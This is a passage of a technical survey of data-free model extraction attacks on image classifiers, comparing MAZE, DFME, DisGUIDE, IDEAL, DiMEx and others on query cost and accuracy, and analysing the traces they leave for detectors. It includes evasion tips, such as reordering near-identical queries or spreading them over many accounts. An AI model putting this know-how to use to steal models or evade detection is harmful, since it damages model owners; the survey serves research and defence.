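In so many dimensions, a single random direction is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. The estimate is typically about 89 degrees from the gradient, so almost all of it is noise. But the small part that points along the gradient is essential. When Truong's group reversed the estimate at random half of the time, the substitute never got beyond 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

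### What the estimates cost

Each image that trains the generator takes $m + 1$ queries, one for the image itself and one for each shifted copy. (These near-duplicates are among the traces a defender can look for.) Each image that trains the substitute takes one. If a cycle has $n_G$ generator steps and $n_S$ substitute steps, the share of queries that trains the substitute is

$$r = \frac{n_S}{n_S + (m+1)\,n_G}.$$

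With one generator step and five substitute steps, $5/7$ of the queries (71%) train the substitute if there is one direction, and $5/16$ (31%) if there are ten. Out of 20 million queries, that would be 14.3 million and 6.25 million.

Truong's group tested whether better estimates were worth this price by counting the queries needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Random directions per image | Queries to reach 85% |
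|---|---|
| 1 | 10.04 million |
| 3 | 10.02 million |
| 5 | 16.33 million |
| 8 | 13.80 million |
| 10 | 20.00 million |

One and three directions clearly took the fewest queries. Eight took fewer than five, so chance evidently plays some part. The group suggests that the generator gets little useful guidance at first, when the substitute is untrained, however accurate the estimates are, so it is better to save queries for later. They say the MAZE paper reports the opposite on CIFAR-10, where the attack failed to learn with very few directions.

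An experiment in *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) indicates how much accuracy an attacker loses by relying on crude gradient estimates. Some services explain each answer with a map of how strongly every pixel influenced it, and the simplest such map is the target's own gradient. An attacker who receives it can compute $\nabla_x L$ exactly. Miura's group ran DFME five times with these maps and five times without them. On CIFAR-10, exact gradients gave 92.3% accuracy after 20 million queries, and estimates gave 80.6%. After one million queries the gap was much wider, 72.1% against 33.6%. On SVHN both versions reached 92.5%.

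### Why the measure of disagreement matters

MAZE measures disagreement with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i f_i \ln\frac{f_i}{\hat f_i}.$$

KL divergence gives the generator a weaker training signal as the two models converge, because it flattens out. Suppose there are two classes, and the substitute gives the first a probability of 0.50. If the target gives it 0.60, the KL divergence is about 0.02. If the target gives it 0.51, the divergence is about 0.0002. The gap between the models has shrunk by a factor of ten and the divergence by a factor of a hundred, and the slope that guides the generator is about ten times smaller. The generator therefore learns more slowly as the remaining disagreements become harder to find.

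DFME instead uses the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' *logits*, which are the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities:

$$L_{\ell_1} = \sum_i |v_i - s_i|,$$

with $v_i$ for the target's logits and $s_i$ for the substitute's. The slope of this distance with respect to each logit is +1 or −1 however small the gap is. The gradient at the image still shrinks somewhat, because the two models respond more and more alike to a change in the image. Truong's group measured this decline and found it slower and smaller than with KL divergence. They also give a mathematical argument for the difference but say that a rigorous proof would need further assumptions.

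Miura's group found good evidence that the loss can limit the attack. With KL divergence, their attack ended at 72.1% on CIFAR-10 whether it used exact gradients or estimates, since even exact gradients don't help if they are close to zero.

### Recovering the logits

A service that returns soft labels gives probabilities, not logits. The usual conversion, called *softmax*, is $f_i = e^{v_i} / \sum_j e^{v_j}$. Taking logarithms gives

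$$\ln f_i = v_i - \ln \sum_j e^{v_j},$$

so each log-probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class but differs from image to image. The attacker can't observe this constant. But if the logits for an image average about zero, subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities removes it.

For example, logits of 2, 0 and −2 become probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Their logarithms are −0.143, −2.143 and −4.143, with a mean of −2.143. Subtracting the mean returns 2, 0 and −2.

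The method depends on the logits averaging to about zero, which Truong's group checked on three kinds of network. The mean logit was within 0.00002 of zero in all of them, and the recovered logits were equally accurate. Without the correction, the log-probabilities differed from the true logits by about 4 to 5, at least as much as the size of the logits themselves.

### Results and their price

The table shows the accuracy of the substitutes that Truong's group trained, including their attempt to reproduce MAZE.

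| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries | SVHN, 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| DFME ($\ell_1$ distance, recovered logits) | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| DFME with uncorrected log-probabilities | 73.2% | 94.4% |
| DFME with KL divergence | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| MAZE, as reproduced by Truong's group | 45.6% | 91.1% |
| *Target model* | *95.5%* | *96.2%* |

DFME's copies reached 0.92 of the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on SVHN. Another 10 million queries raised the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy only to 89.9%. The CIFAR-10 result is more impressive because querying with noise alone had already produced an 84% copy of the SVHN model.

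These budgets don't include the search for good training settings. Truong's group acknowledges this and says that accuracy can be sensitive to the settings. The omission matters more for a real attacker than for a researcher, because an attacker with no real images has no test set for comparing settings.

Price is the other obstacle. *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 20 million queries could cost up to $100,000, which would defeat the purpose of stealing most models. If a model runs on the attacker's own phone or computer, queries are usually free and unlimited, though the attacker still may not be able to read its weights. Truong's group consider their attack a bigger threat to such models than to online services.

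### The dispute over MAZE

Kariyappa and colleagues report that MAZE copies reached 0.90 to 0.99 times their targets' accuracy on the same four tasks on which JBDA had reached 0.13 to 0.69. The *Knockoff Nets* attack, which uses surrogate images, reached 0.52 to 0.97. On these figures, an attacker with no data could do better than one with a few real images or an unsuitable set.

Truong's group could not confirm this. They rebuilt MAZE from the paper's description, and their best copy of a CIFAR-10 model reached 0.48 of the target's accuracy. They say the MAZE team declined to share its code. A later version of the MAZE paper links to a public release of the code.

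The failure to reproduce MAZE's results on CIFAR-10 is limited evidence against the attack. The same rebuilt attack reached 0.95 on SVHN, well within the range that Kariyappa's group report, so the basic method worked. KL divergence can't fully explain the failure, because DFME reached 0.80 on CIFAR-10 with the same loss. The remaining possible causes are the other differences between the two attacks, such as the training procedure and the number of random directions. A poorly chosen setting seems the most likely cause, though neither paper establishes this.

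DFME has also been hard to reproduce, even with public code. Miura's group averaged 80.6% on CIFAR-10, 7.5 points below the original result, and that average excludes failed runs. In a few runs the substitute hardly learned at all, and the group restarted any run that was still below 40% after 10 million queries. An attacker would have had to pay for those runs too, and would have had no test set to show which ones had failed.

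### Two substitutes in place of an estimate

Later attacks mostly avoid estimating the target's gradient. Rosenthal and colleagues train two substitutes on the same queries, starting from different random weights, and reward the generator for images on which the two disagree. If the substitutes name different classes, at least one must differ from the target, so the image is worth a query. The attacker has full access to both substitutes, so it can compute the generator's gradient exactly without querying the target.

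Rosenthal's group also reward the generator for covering all classes evenly, and they borrow experience replay from MAZE. With soft labels, their attack reached 94.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries, and it passed DFME's 88.1% after an average of 3.13 million queries. On CIFAR-100, it reached 69.5% after 10 million queries, compared with the target model's 77.5%.

Only a small part of this improvement comes from saving queries on the generator. DFME already uses 71% of its queries to train the substitute, so using all of them that way would cut the total by less than a third, but the actual reduction was more than sixfold. Exact gradients and reusing old answers probably explain much of the rest.

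In theory, the method can miss mistakes that both substitutes share, because the generator is trained to find inputs on which they disagree. Rosenthal's group say that training could get stuck this way, but they did not see it happen. The generator does not rely on small changes in the target's probabilities, so the method also works when the target returns only hard labels.

According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2025 method called E³ does about as well as conventional GAN-based attacks with roughly 0.5% of their queries, which would be 100,000 instead of 20 million. It relies partly on language to choose samples, so it starts with more outside knowledge than an untrained generator.

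### Starting from noise and stopping blind

An untrained generator produces noise. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, call this the "cold start" problem and say that GAN-based attacks waste thousands of queries before their images become informative. This loss is small in an attack with millions of queries, but it rules the method out for small query budgets. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) shows that images DFME and DisGUIDE produced with 5,000 queries look almost like random noise. This is expected, since 5,000 queries cover fewer than three DFME cycles at the usual settings.

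Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, found that the substitute's accuracy can swing widely as the generator's images change. In one DisGUIDE attack on a CIFAR-10 model, the substitute's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. A researcher can test each version of the substitute on real images and keep the best, but an attacker without real images has to accept whichever version exists when the query budget runs out.

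Such deep dips seem to be uncommon. In the comparison by Nguyen's group, DisGUIDE averaged 80.9% over the last quarter of its queries. Rosenthal's group found that a run's best accuracy exceeded its final accuracy by an average of only 0.2 points with soft labels and one point with hard labels.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a generator that changes less from one cycle to the next. It learns features that stay useful throughout the attack and quickly adjusts to the current substitutes before each round of queries. With hard labels and 10 million queries, the method reached a final accuracy of 85.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.8% for DisGUIDE.

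In the same comparison, DFME reached only 59.1% on CIFAR-10 after 30 million soft-label queries, far below the result in its original paper. One possible reason is that the generator outputs pixel values from −1 to 1, and Nguyen's group deliberately did not rescale the target's data to match, because a real attacker would rarely know the range the target expects. They say that the DisGUIDE experiments had included this rescaling without mentioning it. However, when Rosenthal's group tested a related advantage, knowing how the service normalizes its images, their result changed by only 0.1 points. It is therefore unclear how much matching the target's input format matters, but published accuracies may somewhat overstate what an attacker who has to guess the format would achieve.

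### A generator for adversarial examples

In *DaST*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a similar generator for a different purpose. Like Papernot's group, they wanted a substitute for crafting adversarial examples, but they wanted to build it without seed images.

DaST also rewards the generator for disagreement. Its main addition is a way to keep the generator from producing only a few classes. The generator has a separate branch for each class, and a penalty applies when, for example, a classifier does not label an image from the "7" branch as a 7. Zhou's group use the substitute as this classifier because the target, though ideal, would again require access to its gradient. The substitute's labels come closer to the target's as training goes on.

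The DaST group tested the attack on a digit classifier hosted by Microsoft Azure, using 20 million queries and only hard labels. Up to 98.35% of the adversarial examples made on the substitute fooled the Azure model, compared with 66.25% of those made by the same method on a network trained on the real MNIST images. The Azure model was an easy target, a tutorial example with 91.93% accuracy that the group themselves call too simple. The attack also used far more queries than the 6,400 that Papernot's group sent to MetaMind's model, starting from handwritten digits. The two experiments used different targets and different ways of making the adversarial examples, but working without seed images evidently added greatly to the number of queries DaST needed.

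On CIFAR-10, the soft-label substitute classified only 25.15% of the test images correctly, about the same as the JBDA copy in the experiment by Kariyappa's group. Its adversarial examples still fooled the target up to 59.71% of the time, compared with 59.18% for examples from a network of the same design trained on the real data. When Zhou's group changed the substitute's design to VGG-13, a close relative of the VGG-16 target, the success rate rose to 93.13%.

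## Label-only access and generators that imitate real data

MAZE and DFME train a generator to produce images on which the clone and the target disagree, but this objective doesn't make the images realistic. An attacker with a few real examples can also train the generator to imitate them, as an ordinary GAN does, which can eliminate a large share of the queries. The generator can still learn from this imitation when the target returns only hard labels, which make the gradient estimates in MAZE and DFME nearly useless.

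### A GAN trained on 100 tweets

In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019) attacked DatumBox, an online service that labels text as subjective or objective. Its free licence allowed 1,000 calls a day. They collected tweets, represented each one by how often 1,000 common words appeared in it, and trained a substitute model on the service's hard labels. With 3,000 labelled tweets, the substitute disagreed with the target on 25.8% of test tweets. With 100, it disagreed on 45.0%, which is little better than guessing.

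They then trained a *conditional GAN* on the 100 tweets. Its generator takes a label as well as the random numbers and produces an example matching that label. Adding 100 artificial examples to the 100 real ones cut the disagreement to 27.4%, but adding 300 brought it back up to 31.8%. Shi's group explain that some generated examples have the wrong label, so adding too many does harm.

The attackers never sent the artificial examples to DatumBox. The examples were lists of word counts, not texts, and the generator supplied their labels. The GAN therefore enlarged the training set without adding any queries for DatumBox to detect. It can't have added information about the target beyond those 100 answers, so it probably helped by keeping the substitute from memorizing the few real tweets. The improvement from 45.0% is too large to be chance, but with only 500 test tweets, differences of two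 or three points between the GAN settings mean little.

### Realism and disagreement together

Kariyappa and colleagues combined the two goals in MAZE-PD (for "partial data"), an extension of MAZE for an attacker who holds 100 images from the target's training set, about 0.2% of the total. A third network, the *critic*, learns to give high scores to the real images and low scores to the generator's. The generator then maximizes

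$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big) + \lambda\, c(x), \qquad x = G(z),$$

where $c(x)$ is the critic's score and $\lambda$, set to 10, balances realism against disagreement. The critic only compares images with each other, so training it takes no queries.

The table shows how many queries each attack needed for a copy with 0.90 times the target's accuracy.

| Target | MAZE | MAZE-PD | Reduction |
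|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | more than 30 million | 2.5 million | more than 12 times |
| SVHN | 1.25 million | 0.675 million | 2 times |
| GTSRB | 30 million | 1.25 million | 24 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 10 million | 3 times |

These factors are rough because Kariyappa's group tried only seven query budgets, most of them double the previous one. The smallest budget was 0.625 million queries, so the SVHN figure is probably a misprint, and the true saving on SVHN may be larger. MAZE-PD's copies reached 0.97 to 1.00 times their targets' accuracy.

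The paper shows one generated image per dataset. MAZE-PD's images resemble a garment, a figure 8, a traffic sign and a car, each distinct from its background. MAZE's images have no visible foreground or background. The researchers chose these images as representative and did not measure image quality.

### Why realistic queries go further

A classifier labels every possible input, so two models can disagree on countless inputs that look nothing like a photograph. A generator trained only to find disagreement will produce these inputs too. Correcting the substitute on them takes as many queries as correcting it elsewhere, but improves its accuracy only if the target behaves in a related way on real images. The critic steers the generator towards inputs where a correction is more likely to improve accuracy.

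The critic also helps early in the attack. The attacker can compute its gradient exactly without querying the target model, whereas the estimated gradient of the disagreement is of little use while the substitute is untrained.

Realism alone would not be enough. A generator that imitated 100 images perfectly would produce only those 100 images, and the attacker would soon learn nothing new from them. JBDA has a similar problem when its queries stay too close to the seeds. In MAZE-PD, the disagreement term pushes the generator to keep producing new images.

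### What a hard label hides

MAZE and DFME measure how the target's answer changes when an input moves by 0.001. Suppose the target gives "cat" a probability of 0.700 for one image and 0.699 for the shifted copy. The attacker measures a slope of −1 from these soft labels. With hard labels, the answer is "cat" both times, so the measured slope is zero. In the rare case that the shift crosses the decision boundary, the value for "cat" drops from 1 to 0, and the slope appears to be −1,000. Kariyappa's group therefore suggest hard labels as a natural defence against MAZE, though they expect an attack could still be possible.

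Hard labels also make it more important for the generator to cover every class. A soft label contains some information about all classes, including those the generator never produces. With hard labels, a substitute that is never trained on an image labelled "truck" can't learn which images the target would label that way.

One response is to reconstruct the soft label by measuring how far each image lies from the target's decision boundaries. ZSDB3KD, a 2021 attack that did this, needed about 1,000 queries for a single MNIST image, according to *IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022). *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) puts the attack's total at 4 billion queries for a CIFAR-10 copy with 50.2% accuracy. Later attacks train the generator without the target, which avoids the problem.

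### Imitating shapes and unrelated photographs

Sanyal's group call their own attack DFMS-HL. Its generator minimizes

$$L_G = L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \lambda \sum_{k} \alpha_k \ln \alpha_k .$$

The first term is the usual GAN loss, which is low for images that fool the discriminator. In the second, $\alpha_k$ is the average probability that the substitute gives to class $k$ over a batch of images. With ten classes, the sum is 0 if the substitute puts every image in the same class with certainty, and about −2.30 if the classes are equally common. The generator therefore learns to make plausible images of every class, but it isn't rewarded for images on which the substitute and the victim disagree.

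Training the discriminator requires a set of images to serve as real examples. Sanyal's group tried photographs from CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10, such as furniture and flowers. They also tried 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of overlapping triangles, rectangles and ellipses. For a CIFAR-10 model with 95.6% accuracy, 8 million hard-label queries produced copies with 84.5% accuracy using shapes, 85.5% using ten classes of photographs and 92.1% using forty. For a CIFAR-100 model with 78.5% accuracy, 10 million queries produced copies with 43.6% accuracy using shapes and 72.8% using CIFAR-10 photographs.

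A separate test measured the discriminator's contribution in an attack on a weaker CIFAR-10 model, using shapes. When the group stopped training the discriminator, the copy's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.1% and the images degenerated within a few epochs. The class-balance term added about six points to the copy's accuracy.

The generator's images at first looked much like the data it was imitating. In the attacks that used shapes, the shapes then merged and smoothed until the images resembled an object in front of a background. Sanyal's group take this as a sign that the generator was picking up properties of the target's training data. That is possible, but it could only have learned them indirectly, through the substitute's class predictions for its images.

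*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that an attack using drawn shapes is not truly data-free. The shapes do contain human knowledge of what pictures look like, though they add little work for the attacker, since anyone can draw them with a short program. The choice of shapes also affects the results. In one experiment, large shapes alone gave 80.3%, small shapes alone 56.3% and a mixture 85.9%.

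### Disagreement between two substitutes

DisGUIDE, the attack by Rosenthal and colleagues that trains two substitutes, keeps the search for disagreement and does without realism. Its generator minimizes

$$L_G = -\,s(\hat f_1, \hat f_2) + \lambda \sum_k \alpha_k \ln \alpha_k ,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the two substitutes' predictions, which grows with the gap between them. The second term rewards class balance, as in DFMS-HL. Neither term involves the target's answers.

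With hard labels, DisGUIDE reached 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 8 million queries and 58.7% on CIFAR-100 after 10 million. Its CIFAR-10 result is 3.4 points higher than that of DFMS-HL with shapes, but about four points lower than that of DFMS-HL with forty classes of photographs. According to a poster by Rosenthal's group, the generated images do not resemble the target's training data. An attack with millions of queries can therefore succeed without realistic images, although having good photographs to imitate still helps.

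Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CaBaGE*, keep this objective and make three changes:

- Eight generators share the work of one, so that a single generator stuck on a few kinds of image does less damage.
- The attacker generates 1,000 images at a time and sends only 250, choosing equal numbers from each class where possible and preferring those on which the substitutes disagree most.
- The store of old queries for experience replay is balanced by class, and it tends to keep the examples that the substitutes find hardest.

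CaBaGE also doesn't require the number of target classes in advance. It adds each class to the substitutes when the target first outputs it. With hard labels and the same budgets as DisGUIDE, it reached 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.5% on CIFAR-100. With soft labels, it matched DisGUIDE's CIFAR-100 result after 2.43 million queries instead of 10 million.

The benefit of choosing which images to send is doubtful. In 13 comparisons with smaller budgets, adding this step to the other two raised average accuracy seven times and lowered it six times. The paper shows no sample images, and there is no particular reason to expect realistic ones, since the generators are still trained for disagreement and balance.

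### Small budgets and a disputed count

IDEAL, by Zhang and colleagues, aims at budgets of 25,000 to 2 million hard-label queries. Each cycle starts with a new generator and draws a random class $y$ for every image. The generator minimizes, up to a constant factor in the second term,

$$L_G = -\ln \hat f_y(x) + \lambda \sum_k \alpha_k \ln \alpha_k .$$

The first term is small when the substitute confidently assigns the image to class $y$. Minimizing it is almost the opposite of searching for images to which the substitute and target give different labels, and it resembles the original JBDA step, which raises the score of a point's own class. The attacker then queries the target for the image's label and trains the substitute on it.

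Too much generator training makes the substitute less accurate on real images. In a CIFAR-10 attack with 50 steps per cycle, the substitute classified all the synthetic images correctly, so it could learn little more from them, and its accuracy on real images was 58.7%. With ten steps per cycle, it classified only 63.8% of the synthetic images correctly but reached 68.8% accuracy on real ones.

Zhang's group report that IDEAL reached 87.7% on SVHN after 100,000 queries, while DFME reached 64.8% with the same number. However, Rosenthal's group found that IDEAL's published code sends the target several versions of each image and counts them as one query. For most datasets, it sends the image and its mirror image. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it also shifts the image, and sends up to 162 versions. Without the extra versions, IDEAL reached 72.6% on SVHN. The next table gives hard-label results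 for CIFAR-10 targets with about 94% to 96% accuracy.

| Attack | Queries | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| DFMS-HL, imitating shapes | 8 million | 84.5% |
| DFMS-HL, imitating 40 classes of photographs | 8 million | 92.1% |
| DisGUIDE | 8 million | 87.9% |
| CaBaGE | 8 million | 89.3% |
| IDEAL, as published | 250,000 by its own count | 68.8% |
| IDEAL, without the extra versions | 250,000 | 20.4% |
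| DisGUIDE | 250,000 | 18.1% |
| CaBaGE | 250,000 | 26.0% |

The correction may somewhat underrate IDEAL. The corrected version uses no altered images, although an attacker can mirror a picture of a car and reuse the old answer without a new query. It also comes from a single run. Even so, no attack in the table makes a usable CIFAR-10 copy with 250,000 properly counted queries. Oliynyk and colleagues did much better with fewer queries because Stable Diffusion supplied realistic images from the start.

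IDEAL's images are more varied than DFME's. In samples from attacks on MNIST models, Zhang's group see clear differences between classes in IDEAL's images, whereas DFME's all show similar patterns. But IDEAL's images are far from realistic. A network the group trained on the synthetic images alone, without the target's answers, classified only 22.6% of real house numbers correctly. Training on the same kind of images with the target's answers produced the copy with 87.7% accuracy. Useful queries can therefore be very unlike real data, at least on SVHN, where even noise works well.

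### Searching inside a pretrained generator

DiMEx, by Thesia and Suthar, starts with a generator that can already make realistic pictures. Stable Diffusion turns a compressed description of an image, called a *latent*, into the image itself. In the version they use, a latent has 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384, numbers. DiMEx leaves the generator unchanged and searches for latents whose images make the target uncertain. It maximizes the entropy of the target's answer,

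$$H = -\sum_i f_i \ln f_i ,$$

which is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has all the probability.

Thesia and Suthar search a much smaller space than the full 16,384-dimensional latent space, because searching that directly would take too many queries. A fixed random matrix converts each point in the smaller space to a full latent. The attacker uses a statistical model of the target's answers so far to choose where to search next. The attacker also generates several similar images around each promising latent, so that the substitute can learn how the target's answer changes nearby.

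On SVHN, DiMEx reached 52.1% agreement with the target after 2,000 hard-label queries, and 65.4% with soft labels. The original DFME result was 95.2% accuracy after 2 million soft-label queries. These results are not directly comparable, partly because agreement and accuracy are different measures. DiMEx also uses a generator already trained on a huge collection of images, whereas DFME trains its generator from scratch. The DiMEx targets started from ImageNet-trained weights, which may have made them easier to copy.

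Thesia and Suthar also ran both attacks at equal budgets with hard labels. DFME reached only 35.6% agreement after 2,000 queries, but after 100,000 it was slightly ahead of DiMEx, at 94.1% to 92.4%. A pretrained generator therefore seems to help most early in the attack.

The DFME figures in this comparison are hard to believe. On CIFAR-10, Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% agreement for DFME after 100,000 hard-label queries, although the original attack needed 20 million soft-label queries to reach 88.1% accuracy. A budget of 100,000 queries covers about 56 of DFME's usual cycles, and Zhang's group measured only 64.8% accuracy for DFME on SVHN at that budget. Thesia and Suthar's implementation or targets must differ in some important way, so the size of DiMEx's early lead is uncertain.

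The DiMEx paper does not explain how the attack chooses latents when it receives only hard labels. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, so its entropy is always zero and cannot guide the search. If nothing else guides the search, the realistic images themselves may account for most of the hard-label result. The CIFAR-10 figures fit this explanation. DiMEx reached 68.9% agreement after 10,000 hard-label queries and 83.1% after 100,000. Oliynyk's group got 74% to 79% from 45,000 Stable Diffusion images, which falls between the two. The DiMEx paper does not include a run with randomly chosen latents, which would settle the question.

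The sample images from DiMEx's SVHN attack have digit-like shapes from the first query, but the paper gives no numerical measure of image quality. Thesia and Suthar present data-free attacks as a threat to medical and industrial models, for which suitable public images are scarce. However, their five test datasets show house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects, which probably appeared many times in Stable Diffusion's training data. It is unknown how well the method would work on X-rays.

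## What it means for queries to look unnatural

DFME sends images that don't look like photographs, while DiMEx sends recognizable digits from the first query. Papers on detection may call both kinds unnatural or out-of-distribution, because they use these words to make three different claims.

### Inputs, relations and mixes

A query can be an *unusual input*, one that, on its own, is unlike the data the target model normally receives. To define this precisely, the defender needs a score $a(x)$ that is high for such inputs, and a threshold that only a small share of users' inputs (such as 1%) exceed. An input is unusual if its score is above the threshold. One simple score is $1 - \max_i f_i(x)$, which is high when the target is not confident in any class.

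A series of queries can have *unusual relations*, meaning that the inputs are linked to each other in ways that users' inputs are not. One way to measure this is the distance from each query to the nearest earlier one,

$$d_i = \min_{j<i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. The relations are unusual if these distances, taken together, fall outside the range found in users' queries.

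A batch of queries can also have an *unusual mix*. Each input could have come from a user, but the proportions differ from those of benign traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) writes $P_b$ for the distribution of benign queries and $P_a$ for the attacker's, and models a traffic window that contains an attack as a sample from

$$(1-\rho)\,P_b + \rho\,P_a ,$$

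where $\rho$ is the attacker's share of the queries. The window may come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.

For example, suppose the target gives its top two classes nearly equal probability on 1% of users' images and 30% of an attacker's. In a window of 1,000 benign queries, the defender expects about 10 such images, give or take 3. If the attacker sends a tenth of the queries, the expected number rises to 39. That is far too many to be chance, although 9 of the 39 still come from users and the defender can't tell from any single image who sent it. If the attacker sends only a hundredth of the queries, the expected number is 13, well within the normal range.

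Truong and colleagues copied their SVHN model using real house numbers from only five of the ten digit classes. The copy reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 96.3% when they used all ten. They used soft labels, which give probabilities for the missing digits too. Each query was an ordinary house number, but the set of queries left out half of the digits.

Queries can be related to each other in unusual ways even when the mix of inputs is normal. If someone takes 100 typical photographs and sends each one twice, every image is ordinary and the proportions are normal, but the batch contains 100 identical pairs. Spreading these queries over 200 accounts would hide the pairs from a defender who examines one account at a time, although an input that is unusual by itself would look just as odd in any account.

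### Where papers mix them up

Juuti and colleagues' detector, PRADA, examines the distances between one client's queries, and they state that they do not model what the queries look like. Thesia and Suthar nevertheless cite PRADA as an example of a defence based on out-of-distribution data, and argue that such defences fail against realistic images. But realistic images can also have unusual distances between them.

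*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* claims that all existing attacks send out-of-distribution inputs. As evidence, it compares how confident a CIFAR-10 model was on held-out test images, CIFAR-100 photographs and JBDA images. The model tended to be less confident on the last two. This suggests that attack queries are unusual as a set, but not that each one is unusual, because the model may be as confident on some of them as it is on test images.

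Another problem with the JBDA result is that the paper uses the loss step, which moves an image to where the substitute is less confident. Some of the target's low confidence may therefore come from the direction of the step rather than from the image being unrealistic. The original class-score step moves the opposite way and might give a different result.

*SAME* (2023) distinguishes detectors that examine each sample from those that examine a user's history, and notes that an attacker with several accounts can defeat the second kind.

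### The fixed step in JBDA

Because JBDA changes every value by the same amount, $\lambda$, the distance between a new image with $d$ values and its parent is

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert = \sqrt{\lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^2} = \lambda\sqrt d .$$

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the distance is $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the distance is about 5.5. These figures are derived from the published algorithm, not measured in traffic. For GTSRB, Papernot and colleagues first divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, so the 5.5 is in units of standard deviation, not on a scale from 0 to 1.

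The same distance recurs throughout the attack. With 100 seeds and six rounds, 6,300 of the 6,400 queries are one step away from an earlier query. Two images made from the same parent in different rounds are $2\lambda\sqrt{qd}$ apart, where $q$ is the share of pixels at which retraining changed the sign of the gradient. For MNIST, this distance is 2.8 if a quarter of the signs changed and 4.0 if half did. Every descendant of a seed differs from it by a multiple of 0.1 at each pixel, so the whole family lies on a grid.

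Three things blur this pattern:

- Clipping stops pixels that are already at a limit. Suppose 600 of a digit's 784 pixels are black, and the gradient would make half of these darker still. Those 300 pixels stay at 0 and the other 484 move, so the distance is 0.1 × √484 = 2.2 instead of 2.8.
- A gradient of zero has no sign, so that pixel does not move. If the substitute is so certain of a class that the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1, the whole gradient is zero and the new image is an exact copy of its parent.
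- Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A step of 0.1 is 25.5 of these levels, so rounding turns it into 25 or 26 and changes the distance by up to 2%.

Clipping and zero gradients can only shorten the step, so every synthetic MNIST query lies within 2.8 of an earlier one, apart from the small rounding error. Many of these distances should be close to the same few values.

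JBDA can also produce unusual inputs. The background of an MNIST digit is pure black, and a single step turns many of its pixels a uniform dark grey. The speckle tends to get worse with more steps. After six rounds, each seed has 64 versions, counting the seed itself, which have moved between zero and six times, with an average of three. After three moves, a pixel that always moved in the same direction has changed by 0.3. One step should be harder to notice on a photograph, which already has many small variations.

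### Near-identical pairs in DFME

DFME leaves a different trace because it estimates slopes by querying pairs of almost identical images. Each cycle of seven batches includes 256 generated images and a slightly shifted copy of each, which together make up 512 of the cycle's 1,792 queries, or 29%.

In each MAZE cycle, 1,408 of the 2,048 queries (69%) belong to clusters of 11 near-copies, each made up of an image and its ten shifted copies. These counts use Kariyappa and colleagues' batch size of 128 and, like the JBDA distances, are calculated from the published algorithms and settings.

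The copies are almost identical. DFME shifts an image by a total distance of 0.001 before the generator's last step, and that step can only shrink the difference. Spread over 3,072 values, this is a change of about 0.00002 per value on a scale from −1 to 1. One level in an ordinary image file is 0.008 on the same scale, hundreds of times larger. If the attacker had to send such files, rounding would erase the shift in all but about six of the 3,072 values, on average. The remaining difference would no longer point in the intended direction, so the slope estimate would probably be useless. As published, DFME seems to need an interface that accepts more precise values.

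The attacker can send all 256 images before their shifted copies. Then 255 other queries separate each image from its copy, and a defender who compares each query only with the previous one will miss every pair.

An attacker can also train a generator without sending pairs of near-identical queries. DisGUIDE, for example, trains its generator to find inputs on which its two substitute models disagree. So although near-identical pairs are a sign of slope estimation, their absence does not rule out data-free extraction.

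### Why the generator's images are unrecognizable

The disagreement objective depends on an image only through the two models' answers. Suppose one image shows a truck and another is a patchwork of colours, and for both of them the target gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 and the substitute gives it 0.2. If each model's probabilities for the other classes are also the same for both images, the generator gets the same reward for either one. Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so training is far more likely to arrive at the patchwork. Training favours recognizable images only if the attacker adds something that rewards them, such as the critic in MAZE-PD.

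The example also shows that a query can be unrecognizable to a person without being unusual to the target. The target gives the patchwork a confident answer, so a detector that flags low-confidence queries would miss it.

The images also change throughout the attack. If the generator can make three kinds of image, on which the models disagree by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, it learns to make the first kind. The attacker then trains the substitute on these images, which cuts the disagreement on them to, say, 0.1, so the second kind now earns the highest reward.

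Research on knowledge distillation with such generators describes the same effect. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting and Distribution Mismatch in Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Data* (2021) illustrates it with points on a plane that belong to three classes. The generator produced no points in one round of training that it also produced in another, and after the third round the student had forgotten what it had learned about one class. *Momentum Adversarial Distillation* (2022) warns that these shifts can be large, and trains the student partly on images from a slowly changing average of past generators. *Learning to Retain while Acquiring* (2023) also reports that the distribution of generated samples keeps changing.

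The drift doesn't have to go steadily in one direction. When a substitute forgets old images, its disagreement with the target model on them rises again, and the generator may go back to producing similar images.

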